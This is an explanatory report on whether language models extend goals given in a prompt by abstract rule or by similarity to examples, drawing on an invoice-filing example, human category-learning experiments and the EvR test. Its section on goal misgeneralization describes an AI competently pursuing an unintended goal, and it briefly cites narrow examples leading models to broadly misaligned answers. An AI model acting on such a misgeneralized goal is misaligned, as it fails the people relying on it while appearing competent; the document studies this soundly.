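# Do language models extend goals given in context by abstract rule or by similarity to examples?

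## Goals given by instruction and goals given by example

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to work as assistants, which people use for tasks that nobody programmed in advance. The user describes the task in a few lines or shows how earlier cases were handled, and the model uses that to do the task.

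A prompt of a few lines never covers every case, so the model has to extend the goal it was given to cases the writer did not foresee. Broadly, it can apply a general rule or repeat what was done in the most similar cases. Psychologists drew this distinction decades ago in experiments on how people learn categories, and researchers have tested neural networks for it since 2022.

### What a model reads and what it has stored

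A model's prompt is the text it reads before it answers. A business that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a standing part of the prompt that comes before anything the customer types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, lists the usual contents: an identity for the assistant, instructions, examples and background material.

An instruction is text that states what the model should do. A demonstration is an example input paired with a response or action. A prompt in OpenAI's guide uses both. It tells the model to label product reviews as positive, negative or neutral in a single word, then gives three labelled reviews. According to OpenAI, the model "implicitly 'picks up' the pattern" from such examples and applies it to new input. This explanation leaves open what kind of pattern the model picks up. One of the three reviews calls the battery life okay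 and the ear pads cheap, and is labelled neutral. Suppose a customer writes that the battery died within a week. The sentiment is clearly negative, but the example with the most similar wording is labelled neutral.

In-context information is everything in the prompt. The model reads it during use, without any change to its weights (the numerical parameters set by training). In-weights information is what training has stored in those weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, separate the two because a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, might generalize differently from each. For example, a model used as an office assistant relies on its weights for what an invoice is and on its prompt for what this particular office does with invoices.

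Instructions and demonstrations in a model's context can convey the same task. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) adds explanations as a third form, and points out that researchers have paid less attention to how these forms interact.

A case is out of distribution when it differs from the cases in training or in the prompt in a way that matters for the task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard statistical definition, in which the test data do not follow the same distribution as the training data. When a prompt has only three or four demonstrations, almost any new input differs from them somehow, so this report counts only differences that matter for the task. A new invoice number does not make an invoice out of distribution, but a combination of features that no earlier invoice had may well do so.

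### A large invoice from supplier X

Suppose an assistant handles the inbox of a small firm. The owner wants it to archive every invoice above £1,000 and leave the rest alone. She puts three earlier cases in the prompt instead of stating this rule. She left alone a small invoice from supplier X and a small one from supplier W, and she archived a large one from W. Now a large invoice arrives from X.

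A rule-based assistant uses the fewest features that account for the three cases. Size accounts for all three, but supplier does not, because one of W's invoices was kept and the other was archived. So the assistant archives the new invoice, even though none of X's invoices has been archived before.

An exemplar-based assistant compares the new invoice with each earlier one on every feature. The new invoice shares its supplier with one that stayed in the inbox and its size with one that went to the archive. These resemblances are equally strong, so Chan and colleagues, whose test has exactly this structure, expect such a learner to choose each answer equally often. In a real office, other features would probably break the tie, because X's invoices also share a letterhead, a layout and perhaps a clerk's name. If those count as features too, the new invoice is much more similar to X's old one,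 so the assistant leaves the new £4,000 invoice in the inbox.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, define a rule-based decision as one that rests on the minimal features that support the boundary between categories. An exemplar-based decision rests on similarity to known members of a category, so it draws on many or all features. They describe the difference as a continuum in the number of features used, which makes sense for the invoices. "Archive large invoices from W" also fits all three cases. It is a rule in the everyday sense, since the owner could write it on a card, but it uses two features where one would do, and it leaves X's large invoice in the inbox.

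The three cases are also consistent with that narrower policy. Dasgupta and colleagues make the general point that data always underdetermine what a learner should do with unseen cases, so what it does reveals its inductive bias, the leaning it brings to the data. Neither a rule-based nor an exemplar-based leaning is always better. An exemplar-based learner does badly when the examples leave out some combinations of features but the user still expects it to treat those combinations consistently. A rule-based learner over-generalizes in domains with many rare special cases. For example, if X is the firm's landlord and the owner keeps every rent bill in the inbox on purpose, the assistant that goes by resemblance handles the large invoice correctly.

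Whether a model extends a goal by abstract rule or by similarity determines which accidental features of a prompt's examples it reproduces. This is why Anthropic, in *Prompting best practices*, tells developers to vary their examples enough that the model "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". Afonin et al. (2026) found that narrow examples in a prompt, sometimes only two, can lead models to give broadly misaligned answers.

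### Which source wins, and how the goal is extended

Suppose the owner now adds the instruction "Archive invoices above £1,000" and keeps the three cases below it. The prompt then has two sources for one goal. If the assistant does something odd, we can ask whether it followed the instruction or the demonstrations and, whichever it followed, whether it extended the goal by rule or by similarity. The answers can combine in any of four ways, but people easily confuse the two questions because the source of the goal and the way it was extended can each lead to the same misfiled invoice.

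| | Extended by rule | Extended by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal from the instruction** | The assistant archives a £4,000 invoice from a supplier that has never written before, because the amount is above £1,000. | The assistant archives a £950 bill for roof repairs, because it looks like the bills that usually come to more than £1,000. |
| **Goal from the demonstrations** | The assistant infers from the three cases that size decides, and archives the large invoice from X. | The assistant leaves the large invoice from X alone, because it looks like the small one from X that stayed in the inbox. |

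A model could extend an instruction by similarity (the top right cell) even though the instruction states a rule, because the model still has to interpret the words. "Above £1,000" leaves little to interpret, but if told to "archive the important invoices", a model could pick those that resemble invoices people tend to call important.

Anthropic's advice on its own models shows that a model can follow an instruction without extending it to similar cases. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", even when no example conflicts with the instruction, so a developer who wants a format throughout a document should ask for it in every section. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes the opposite tendency. A brief instruction steers most of that model's behaviours, and a developer who wants it to stop and ask only when necessary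 can describe the kind of occasion without listing every case. Anthropic also suggests replacing a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a speech engine will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them, because the model can generalize from the explanation.

This is practical advice from a vendor, and the page includes no controlled comparison to support it. It also does not clearly separate extension by rule from extension by similarity, because a model that formats only the first section may be correctly applying a narrower rule than the developer intended.

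Experiments tend to isolate one of the two questions. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set an instruction against demonstrated turns that contradicted it. When the instruction asked for one fixed phrase, average rates of following it ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models. These rates show whether models followed the instruction or the examples, but not whether they extended the examples by rule or by similarity. Every demonstrated turn in those trials repeated the same rival phrase whatever the question, so a rule ("always answer with this phrase") and a comparison with earlier turns predict the same next answer. The invoice test of Chan and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it contains no instruction that could compete with the examples.

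For the same reason, the owner learns little when her assistant correctly archives X's large invoice. It may have followed the instruction or inferred the rule from the demonstrations. She would need demonstrations that contradict the instruction to find out which of the two it follows. To learn how it extends demonstrations, she would need to remove the instruction and try a case where following the rule and going by similarity lead to different actions.

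It is a simplification to say that a model follows either the instruction or the examples. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as if it were another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%. They then added a single sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed. An ordinary sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs" reversed the preference, making "mouse" more likely again, while one that fit the instruction, with a letter eating the crumbs, changed almost nothing.

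Without the redefinition, such sentences had little effect, so the usage changed how the model used the instruction rather than simply outweighing it. How far this carries over to goals is uncertain. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested one model on next-word probabilities, and they allow that part of the effect may be priming, in which a word becomes more likely because it has just appeared. Still, the result is a reason to treat the four cells of the table as clear cases with mixtures in between.

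### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

When the assistant leaves X's £4,000 invoice in the inbox, something has gone wrong, but the assistant has not broken down. It can open the attachment and read the amount, and it archives W's large invoices without fault. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, start from the observation that two learned functions can do equally well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which of them a training run produces depends on inductive bias and on chance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the new situation:

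- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would quickly get it to do the task well. Its behaviour fits a goal if the behaviour can be seen as performing the corresponding task well, with no further tuning. In this sense, the assistant's goal is a pattern in what it does. Shah and colleagues add that these working definitions don't require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one.

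The definition covers goals that come from a prompt, where the demonstrations replace training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a language model whose prompt demonstrated only algebra problems with two unknowns. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model responded to the user with the question "What's 6?".

Losing competence is different from pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the invoice from X arrives as a sideways photograph, and the assistant misreads the amount and files the invoice at random. No alternative goal explains that behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently out of distribution. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently advances an unintended goal.

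Extending a goal by similarity does not always produce goal misgeneralization in this sense. An assistant that is evenly split on whether to archive X's large invoices, and archives half of them, is unreliable, but it is hardly pursuing another goal well. Extending a goal by rule does not always prevent misgeneralization either. If the owner's examples had contained only large invoices from W and only small ones from X, "archive whatever W sends" would have fitted them as simply as the rule she meant.

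The two failures call for different remedies. Langosco and colleagues argue that competently pursuing a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. Greater ability does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that better planning toward a wrong goal could make matters worse, and an assistant that reads invoices more accurately will still leave X's invoices in the inbox.

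Tests of models therefore have to score ability and goal separately. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) does this for small language models by giving them instructions that ask for a well-defined departure from a familiar task, then grading their answers against the ordinary solution. A model that still produces the ordinary solution can do the task but has not taken up the goal in its prompt. Its behaviour then comes from in-weights information, a third possible source alongside the instruction and the demonstrations.

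## Experiments on rules and similarity in people

Psychologists have mostly studied rules and similarity using categories instead of goals. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sees drawings one at a time, guesses which of two categories each belongs to, and hears whether the guess was right. The volunteer then classifies new drawings without feedback, and researchers use these answers to infer whether the volunteer relied on a rule or on similarity to the earlier drawings.

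### Similarity to remembered examples

In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the context model, in which people can learn a category by remembering individual examples, without summarizing them, and sort a new item by its similarity to those examples. Robert Nosofsky developed this into the generalized context model in papers published in 1984 and 1986. Even some critics of his model have called it arguably the most successful formal model of its kind.

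The model treats each item as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. In its most common form, the similarity of two items is

s = exp(−c Σ w |difference|)

The sum runs over the features. For each one, |difference| is the distance between the two items on that feature and w is the share of attention the person gives it, with the shares adding up to 1. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls toward zero as items move apart. The exponential curve comes from Roger Shepard, whose 1987 review found that generalization falls off in about this way for many kinds of stimuli. The probability of choosing a category is then

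P(category) = summed similarity to that category's examples ÷ summed similarity to all examples

The parameter c is called sensitivity. The higher it is, the more similar an example must be to influence the answer. Nosofsky expects c to rise with practice, as people get better at telling the examples apart.

The three invoices from the earlier example show what c and w do. Size and supplier each take the value 0 or 1. The new large invoice from X differs from X's small one in size, from W's large one in supplier, and from W's small one in both. With c at 4 and attention split evenly, its similarities to these three are 0.135, 0.135 and 0.018, respectively. The owner archived only W's large invoice, so the probability of archiving the new one is 0.135 out of 0.289, or 47%. This is slightly below 50% because W's small invoice counts a little against archiving. If c drops to 1, W's small invoice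 counts for much more and the probability falls to 38%. With c back at 4 and 90% of the attention on size, the probability rises to 94%.

An exemplar model that puts almost all its weight on size behaves almost exactly like a rule about size, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Nosofsky's working hypothesis is that people learn to shift attention toward the features that help them. Tenenbaum goes further and treats rules and similarity as special cases of a single Bayesian method.

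The exemplar account can explain some results that look like abstraction. People often correctly classify the most typical member of a category without having seen it before, sometimes more accurately than the examples they practised on. The exemplar model predicts this advantage without assuming that people have formed a summary of the category, because the typical member resembles many stored examples at once, while any one of those examples may closely resemble only itself.

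### Rules with exceptions

The rule account is older than the similarity account. In 1956 Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin described category learning as hypothesis testing, in which a person tries one rule and replaces it when it fails. But many categories have no simple rule that always works. To handle such categories, Nosofsky, who also helped develop the similarity account, proposed the rule-plus-exception model (RULEX) with Palmeri and McKinley in 1994. In this model, a learner adopts a simple rule about one feature and memorizes the occasional cases that break it.

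He and his colleagues trained 227 people on nine examples that Medin and Schaffer had devised. Each example had four features. No single feature sorted all nine examples correctly, but a rule about either the first or the third sorted seven. Both RULEX and the exemplar model fitted the average answers to seven new items. But the two most common patterns of individual answers matched those two rules. The standard exemplar model, which gave everyone the same attention weights, did very badly at reproducing these patterns.

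Defenders of the exemplar model responded by letting subgroups of people attend to different features. This version accounted for 88% of the variance in the individual patterns, but it did so by assigning more than nine in ten people to groups that placed about 95% of their attention on one feature. In practice, that seems little different from following a rule with exceptions.

Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) give a more subjective reason for the return of rule models, which is that people have a strong impression of forming rules when they learn categories. That impression could be mistaken. Lance Rips had offered a better argument in 1989, by showing that people can judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, a size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they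 knew of. One group judged it more similar to a quarter, but another group judged it more likely to be a pizza. Pizzas vary in size much more than quarters do, so people seem to have applied a rule that a quarter must have almost exactly the right diameter.

Exemplar theorists reply that people may use a high c for quarters and a low one for pizzas. This explanation was added after the fact, but it has some independent support. In 1994, Koen Lamberts taught people two families of faces and then told them that each new face was either a brother or a cousin of someone they had seen. People required a closer resemblance for brothers than for cousins. If this is right, a few words of instruction can change how people use similarity without replacing it with a rule.

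### Mistakes by people who know the rule

Experiments in which the experimenter states the rule at the start are the closest to a prompt with both an instruction and demonstrations. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks published the classic version in 1991. They told people that an imaginary animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "Digger" otherwise. People practised on eight drawings, which also varied in neck and tail length. Then they saw eight new animals, each identical to a practice animal except in whether it had spots.

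This change altered the category of half of the new animals. For example, a round animal with six legs and no spots is a Digger, but the same animal with spots is a Builder, even though it looks almost exactly like a known Digger. The rule classifies all the new animals correctly, but people were slower or less accurate on the misleading ones, whose category had changed. In some later versions of the experiment, the error rate on these animals was 20 to 40 percentage points higher.

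All the practice animals followed the rule, so the examples did not contradict the instruction. People made errors because they judged new animals by their similarity to the examples. In the inbox case, this would be like the owner stating her £1,000 rule, adding three examples that all obeyed it, and still finding X's large invoice unarchived.

Allen and Brooks also had a group who never heard the rule and just memorized which animal was which. This group tended to put a misleading animal with its lookalike, whereas people who knew the rule were more likely to follow it, so they had not simply forgotten it. In his doctoral thesis on the same task, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen (1990) found that people usually noticed their mistakes immediately, and he suggests that they may have used the rule to check answers that came from memory. When he had people put accuracy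 first, they slowed down a great deal and still made more mistakes on misleading animals. Fewer than half of them mentioned resemblance to old animals when he asked what caused the mistakes. Third graders behaved much like the adults. The effect disappeared when Allen replaced the drawings with written lists of features, perhaps because it is harder to remember each list individually.

In a 1993 follow-up, Glenn Regehr and Brooks found the effect when each animal was a distinctive whole, but not when it was a collection of interchangeable parts. The effect also disappeared when they changed the new animals' necks and tails. These parts were irrelevant to the rule, but changing them made the animals look less like their twins.

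Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two flaws in the original design. First, the misleading group never included animals with all three of their category's features, which are the easiest to sort. Second, a person who checks the features in the order the rule lists them can stop after two for every non-misleading animal but always needs the third for a misleading one. They corrected for both flaws and kept the written rule in view throughout. In their first experiment, with 24 students, the effect was no longer significant. It returned very strongly in their second, where the twins differed in body shape instead of spots. This change made the twins look more alike (ten other students picked the reshaped twin as the closer match 76% of the time).

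| Difference between twins | Animals in the analysis | Errors, same category as twin | Errors, opposite category (misleading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | Equally hard ones only | 6% | 10% |
| Spots | All | 3% | 16% |
| Body shape | Equally hard ones only | 3% | 45% |
| Body shape | All | 3% | 43% |

The 45% error rate is remarkable because people had the rule on the desk in front of them. The twins in the first row also shared four features out of five but led to fewer errors, so similarity seems to override a known rule only when the match is very close. Thibaut and Gelaes also got the effect with animals cut into parts and scattered around the screen, so the match doesn't have to involve the whole shape, contrary to what Regehr and Brooks had thought.

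The effect also depended on practice. Among 190 students who did this task under various conditions, it was larger after practice with eight animals than with twenty, and it tended to grow as the same animals were repeated. Sixty-eight of the students made no mistakes on misleading animals, but took an average of 1.69 seconds to sort them, compared with 1.42 seconds for the other animals. The resemblance apparently slowed them down even when they followed the rule.

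A further objection to the Builders and Diggers task is that a rule of the form "at least two out of three" is close to a measure of resemblance to an ideal Builder, so it is sensible to pay attention to similarity. *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2002) therefore made similarity useless for finding the right answer. *Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010) reported a fuller series of four experiments, in which a typical rule put a figure in category A if its middle contained a cross, its top was a curly line and its sides were upside-down triangles. People saw 12 figures that obeyed the rule, three times each, and then judged 96 new ones, half of which obeyed it. The rule didn't mention the body or antennae, but within each half, some figures had the same body and antenna shapes as earlier examples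 and others had shapes that no example had shown.

People made few errors, between 5% and 9% on average. They were still faster to accept a figure that obeyed the rule when its irrelevant parts looked familiar, even when the experimenters told them after every answer whether it was correct. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the influence of examples is mandatory and outside conscious control. But Allen found that people could control it when he changed the rule so that nearly every item went against their earlier experience. Perhaps people can keep similarity from changing their answers when they have a strong reason to, but cannot avoid being slowed by it.

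*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes an attempt to reproduce these results with a computer model that chooses on each trial between applying the rule and recalling an example. Using only the rule, the model made about two errors in 98 trials and was 5 milliseconds faster on familiar-looking figures. Using only examples, it was 199 milliseconds faster on those figures but made 48 errors. A mixture of the two could match people's errors and speeds in the version without feedback. With feedback, the model learned to avoid recalling examples because doing so often led to errors, and it lost most of the similarity effect, but people did not.

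In all these experiments, people were told the rule, but familiar details also interfere when people have to infer it. In *Object Bias Disrupts Rule-Based Generalization in Adults Across Domains*, Orticio and Christie showed adults sequences that followed a simple pattern and then asked them to choose between new sequences. Adults often chose a sequence that had the wrong pattern but contained an element from the original sequences over one that had the right pattern and unfamiliar elements.

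### Beyond the trained range

A learner who relies only on remembered examples should fail to extrapolate. Suppose a person learns that 10 goes with 20, 15 with 30 and 20 with 40, and then has to say what goes with 30. Someone who has learned the doubling rule answers 60, but a learner that averages the remembered answers cannot go above 40, however it weights them.

In experiments of this kind, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had people learn how one quantity depended on another over a limited range and then make predictions outside it. The predictions continued past the values people had seen, which rules out simple averaging, but departed systematically from the true curve, as though people were extending a line from the nearest examples. DeLosh and his colleagues favoured a mixture of this sort, in which a person recalls similar examples and then extrapolates from them. *The conceptual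 basis of function learning and extrapolation* (McDaniel and Busemeyer, 2005) later gave the competing rule models an explicit account of learning, so that researchers could test them against associative models on more equal terms.

In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke tested whether people categorize new items by a rule or by similarity to examples. Their items were rectangles that varied in height, with a small line inside that varied in position. A rule based on one of these features divided most of the items into two categories, and two exceptions each had a category of their own. The study compared responses to two new items that were equally far from the rule's boundary, one of them much closer to an exception. If people went by similarity, they should have put the closer item in the exception's category more often. They put it there 11% of the time, compared with 10% for the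 other item.

This result is weaker evidence for rules than it looks, because Erickson and Kruschke printed numbers on the display to help people judge the features, and the numbers may have changed which items seemed alike. In a repetition without the numbers, people put the item near the exception into the exception's category 34% of the time and the other item only 4%, as an exemplar model predicts. Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008), in *Rule-based extrapolation*, nevertheless regard extrapolation by rule as a continuing challenge for such models, because people sometimes follow the rule even for a new item whose closest match is a known exception. How far people extrapolate by rule evidently depends a good deal on how the experimenter presents the items.

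### One system or two

Results like these led several researchers to propose that the mind uses both methods. Erickson and Kruschke's model, ATRIUM, has one part that learns a boundary on a single feature and another that stores examples. A gate learns how much weight to give each part for different items, so the stored examples affect responses mainly near exceptions. COVIS, which Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in the same year, assigns the two methods to different brain circuits. A verbal system tests rules that people can put into words and relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex. A slower, implicit system learns from feedback which response goes with which region of the space of possible items. It depends on part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain.

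The best evidence for such a division comes from experiments in which people learn categories while doing a second task. In one, students had to remember which of two digits was larger in value and which was printed larger. This badly impaired their learning of a simple rule about one feature, but hardly delayed their learning of categories that depended on three features at once, which none of them could describe afterwards. If a single system learned both kinds of category, the second task should have impaired learning of the harder categories at least as much.

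Exemplar theorists object that many of the other findings can be explained without two systems. When they refitted both models to the rectangle experiment without the printed numbers, ATRIUM explained 98.5% of the variance with eight adjustable parameters, and the generalized context model explained 97.3% with three. With the numbers, ATRIUM had explained 97.7% and the generalized context model 89.9%. The exemplar theorists admit that they added some extensions to their model after seeing the data, and that a model with enough of these can never be proved wrong.

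They also limit their claim to people who choose their own strategy. In 1989 Nosofsky and colleagues told people which rule to use for a set of categories, and the exemplar model failed dramatically, while a rule model did well. When people learned the same categories without being told a rule, the result was the reverse. So the single-system argument, even if correct about learning from examples, doesn't extend to people who have been given a rule.

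The method people use also depends on the materials. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people use rules for items they easily confuse and remembered examples for distinct items. This agrees with the experiments on classifying animals, in which distinctive drawings produced large similarity effects and lists of words produced none.

### New tasks from an instruction

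People can often do a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing or reading how, an ability psychologists call rapid instructed task learning. In laboratory experiments, people receive arbitrary pairings, such as which button to press for which unfamiliar symbol, and apply them accurately from the first trial. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, contrasts this with macaques, which need many rewarded trials to learn even simple pairings. Brain imaging shows that activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex represents the instructed task before the person has practised it.

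Instructions help only when they describe something a person can apply deliberately. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, told people the best strategy for two kinds of category. This helped when the strategy was a simple rule, but not for "information-integration" categories, where the right answer depends on combining several features in a way that is hard to verbalize.

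First-trial success shows that people can act on an instruction without any examples to imitate, but they may act on it differently once they have some. Allen tentatively concluded that resemblance to earlier cases may become more important with practice, at least for some common kinds of material. In the animal experiments, 40 practice trials were enough for this resemblance to interfere.

Kumar argues that evolution gave humans a bias toward following instructions, much as developers train language models on instructions paired with suitable responses. This is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it could support a different conclusion. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children watched an adult complete a simple task with some unnecessary steps and copied those steps, while chimpanzees skipped them. Kumar takes the children's copying as a sign that they were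 ready to be taught, but the chimpanzees were the ones who separated the purpose of the demonstration from its details.

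## How a test can separate rules from similarity

A learner's answer to one new case rarely shows how the learner reached it. The assistant might send the large invoice from supplier X to the archive because it follows a rule about size, or because it happens to give W's large invoice more weight than X's small one. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore ask about the same new case after three different sets of examples, and infer the learner's method from how its answers differ.

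They use "discriminant" for the feature that decides the category and "distractor" for the irrelevant feature that might mislead the learner. In the inbox, size is the discriminant and supplier is the distractor. The test case is always a large invoice from X, and the correct action is to archive it.

### Three sets of examples

In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees large invoices from W that the owner archived and small invoices from X that she kept. Size and supplier predict her choice equally well. If the learner then archives a large invoice from X, it has picked up on size more readily than on supplier. This preference is called feature-level bias, and it is separate from whether the learner uses a rule or similarity. People's tendency to group new objects by shape rather than colour, for example, does not show whether they use a rule.

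In the zero-shot condition, the examples include large and small invoices from W and none from X. This condition is a baseline because a rule about size and similarity to the examples give the same answer. The rule sends the new invoice to the archive. Similarity does too, because the invoice is the same size as the archived ones and its supplier appears in none of the examples. A learner that fails here has not learned that size matters, or cannot handle an unfamiliar supplier.

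The partial exposure condition adds small invoices from X, which the owner kept in the inbox. The size rule already classifies these correctly, so a rule-based learner has no reason to change its answer. But an exemplar-based learner becomes less likely to archive the new one, because it now has examples from X that were kept.

Two scores summarize the results:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

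EvR = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Accuracy here means the share of large invoices from X that the learner archives. Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5 for a learner that always goes by supplier to 0.5 for one that always goes by size. EvR (exemplar versus rule) is zero for a rule-based learner and rises toward 1 the more the added examples lower accuracy.

### The invoices in numbers

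When each feature has only two values, the exemplar model from the psychology experiments reduces to multiplication. Each mismatch multiplies the similarity of two invoices by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 0.2 for both size and supplier, and the owner shows her three original examples. The new invoice then has a similarity of 0.2 to W's large one, 0.2 to X's small one and 0.04 to W's small one. She archived only W's large one, so

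P(archive) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.45

If she shows W's large invoice twice, the probability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or 0.63, although she has given the model no new information about what decides the matter. This matters for the test because Dasgupta and colleagues keep the two categories the same size, so half of their partial exposure examples correspond to large invoices from W and a quarter to each kind of small invoice. An exemplar-based learner can therefore score well above 50%, which is why EvR compares the learner's score with the zero-shot baseline and not with chance.

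Now suppose that the model gives size a lot of weight and supplier very little, with mismatch factors of 0.04 for size and 0.9 for supplier. After the three original examples, it archives the new invoice with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.04 + 0.036), or 0.92, much as a rule about size would. The table shows how this model and three others do on the full test with the balanced examples. The scores are calculated from unrounded values.

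| Learner | Cue conflict | Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Feature-level bias | EvR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Exemplar model, mostly size | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Exemplar model, mostly supplier | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.46 | 0.45 |
| Rule learner with no preferred feature | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exemplar model that attends mostly to size has an EvR of almost zero, so it would look rule-based on EvR alone. Its large feature-level bias suggests that it may have favoured size from the start. The model that attends mostly to supplier has the highest EvR, even though it uses the same method as the other two exemplar models. EvR is therefore hard to interpret without the cue-conflict result.

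Even the two scores together can fail to distinguish a rule learner from a similarity-based model that has learned to shift its attention toward the useful feature, as Nosofsky supposes people do. Such a model would weight both features equally after the cue-conflict examples, where neither is more useful, and would attend mostly to size in the other conditions, so its scores would be almost the same as the rule learner's.

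### Learners whose method is known

To check that EvR measures what they intended, Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to learners whose method they already knew. The learners classified points on a plane, where each combination of features formed a cloud around one corner of a square. The two coordinates were interchangeable, so no feature-level bias could confuse the result.

Logistic regression, which separates two categories with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. A line that divides the clouds by the first coordinate also puts the added examples on the correct side, so adding them does not tilt the line. A Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on closeness to the training points, had a high EvR. When the researchers shortened the distance over which each point influenced the prediction, EvR rose further. A neural network with two hidden units fell between the regression and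 the Gaussian process.

Changing the regression's inputs and penalties also made it more or less rule-like. Adding a third input, the product of the two coordinates, let it treat a particular combination as special and raised its EvR well above zero. Penalizing large coefficients lowered EvR again, and a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients all the way to zero reduced it to zero. This is the best evidence that EvR tracks how many features a learner uses.

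The results for neural networks are harder to explain. Wider networks had a higher EvR. Depth lets a network represent more complicated functions, but a deep network scored about the same as a wide one with the same number of units. Greater capacity seems to allow exemplar-based generalization, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause.

### Film reviews and faces

For a test on text, they trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. Networks trained only on reviews without the word correctly classified 84% of reviews containing it. When the training data also included reviews with "film", but only of the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1%, which gives an EvR of 0.54.

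Some of this drop came from feature-level bias, because a single word is easier to learn than sentiment. The figure of 0.54 therefore probably overstates how exemplar-based the networks were. In the cue-conflict condition they were correct only 19.7% of the time, which means they mostly relied on the word. They did better under partial exposure, so they had learned something about sentiment.

The experiments on photographs of celebrities separate the two biases better because they covered six pairs of features. In some pairs, such as lipstick and an open mouth, the two features were about equally easy for the image networks to learn. EvR varied with feature-level bias, but the fitted line predicted a positive EvR even for a pair with no such bias. The networks' depth and width made no consistent difference.

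More training data also made a network worse in one test with the photographs. Blond men are rare in the collection, and the researchers left them out of training and used them as the test. A small network trained to recognize men classified the blond men correctly 60% of the time. When the researchers also removed blond women from its training data, accuracy rose to 75%. When the task was to recognize blond hair, removing men with other hair colours raised accuracy from 50% to 68%.

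### Why correlation is not enough

A simpler explanation of these results is that the networks respond to correlation. The discriminant and distractor are correlated at 0.58 in the partial exposure examples and uncorrelated in the zero-shot examples. EvR may only measure how strongly a learner reacts to this correlation.

To test the idea, Dasgupta and colleagues changed the mix of examples while keeping the correlation at 0.58. Suppose there are 200 large and 200 small invoices. Under partial exposure, W sent all the large ones and X sent 100 of the small ones. The correlation is the same if X sent 50 of the large invoices and 165 of the small ones, but the equal-weights exemplar model archives a large invoice from X with probability 0.63 after the first mix and 0.70 after the second. In the experiments, the networks also did much better after mixes of the second kind, close to their zero-shot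 accuracy.

A large invoice from X is no longer a new combination in the second mix, which makes this comparison less striking. This was unavoidable because, with balanced categories, only the partial exposure mix has a correlation of 0.58 and leaves that combination out. Still, the result shows that a single coefficient doesn't capture which combinations the learner has seen, and these matter most for extrapolation.

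So two ways of reducing a correlation may affect a learner differently. Dasgupta and colleagues found such a difference in the task with points on a plane, although their main text and appendix are inconsistent about which way worked better. They found no clear difference with the photographs.

### Whether the distinction is real

If an exemplar model can behave just like a rule, "rule" and "similarity" may be two names for the same thing. Hahn and Chater (1998) raise this worry in *Similarity and rules*. A procedure for calculating similarity is itself a kind of rule, and any rule can be rewritten as a measure of similarity that counts two cases as identical if the rule treats them alike and as completely different otherwise.

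They distinguish rules from similarity by how a learner matches a new case to what it has stored. A rule's condition is more abstract than the case, and it either applies or does not. For example, "If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" ignores size and colour, and an animal cannot partly satisfy it. A similarity comparison matches the new case with something equally specific, and the match is a matter of degree. The rewritten rule does not count as similarity because it has no degrees. By the same standard, the exemplar model that gives most weight to size does not follow a rule, because it still compares the new invoice with each old one.

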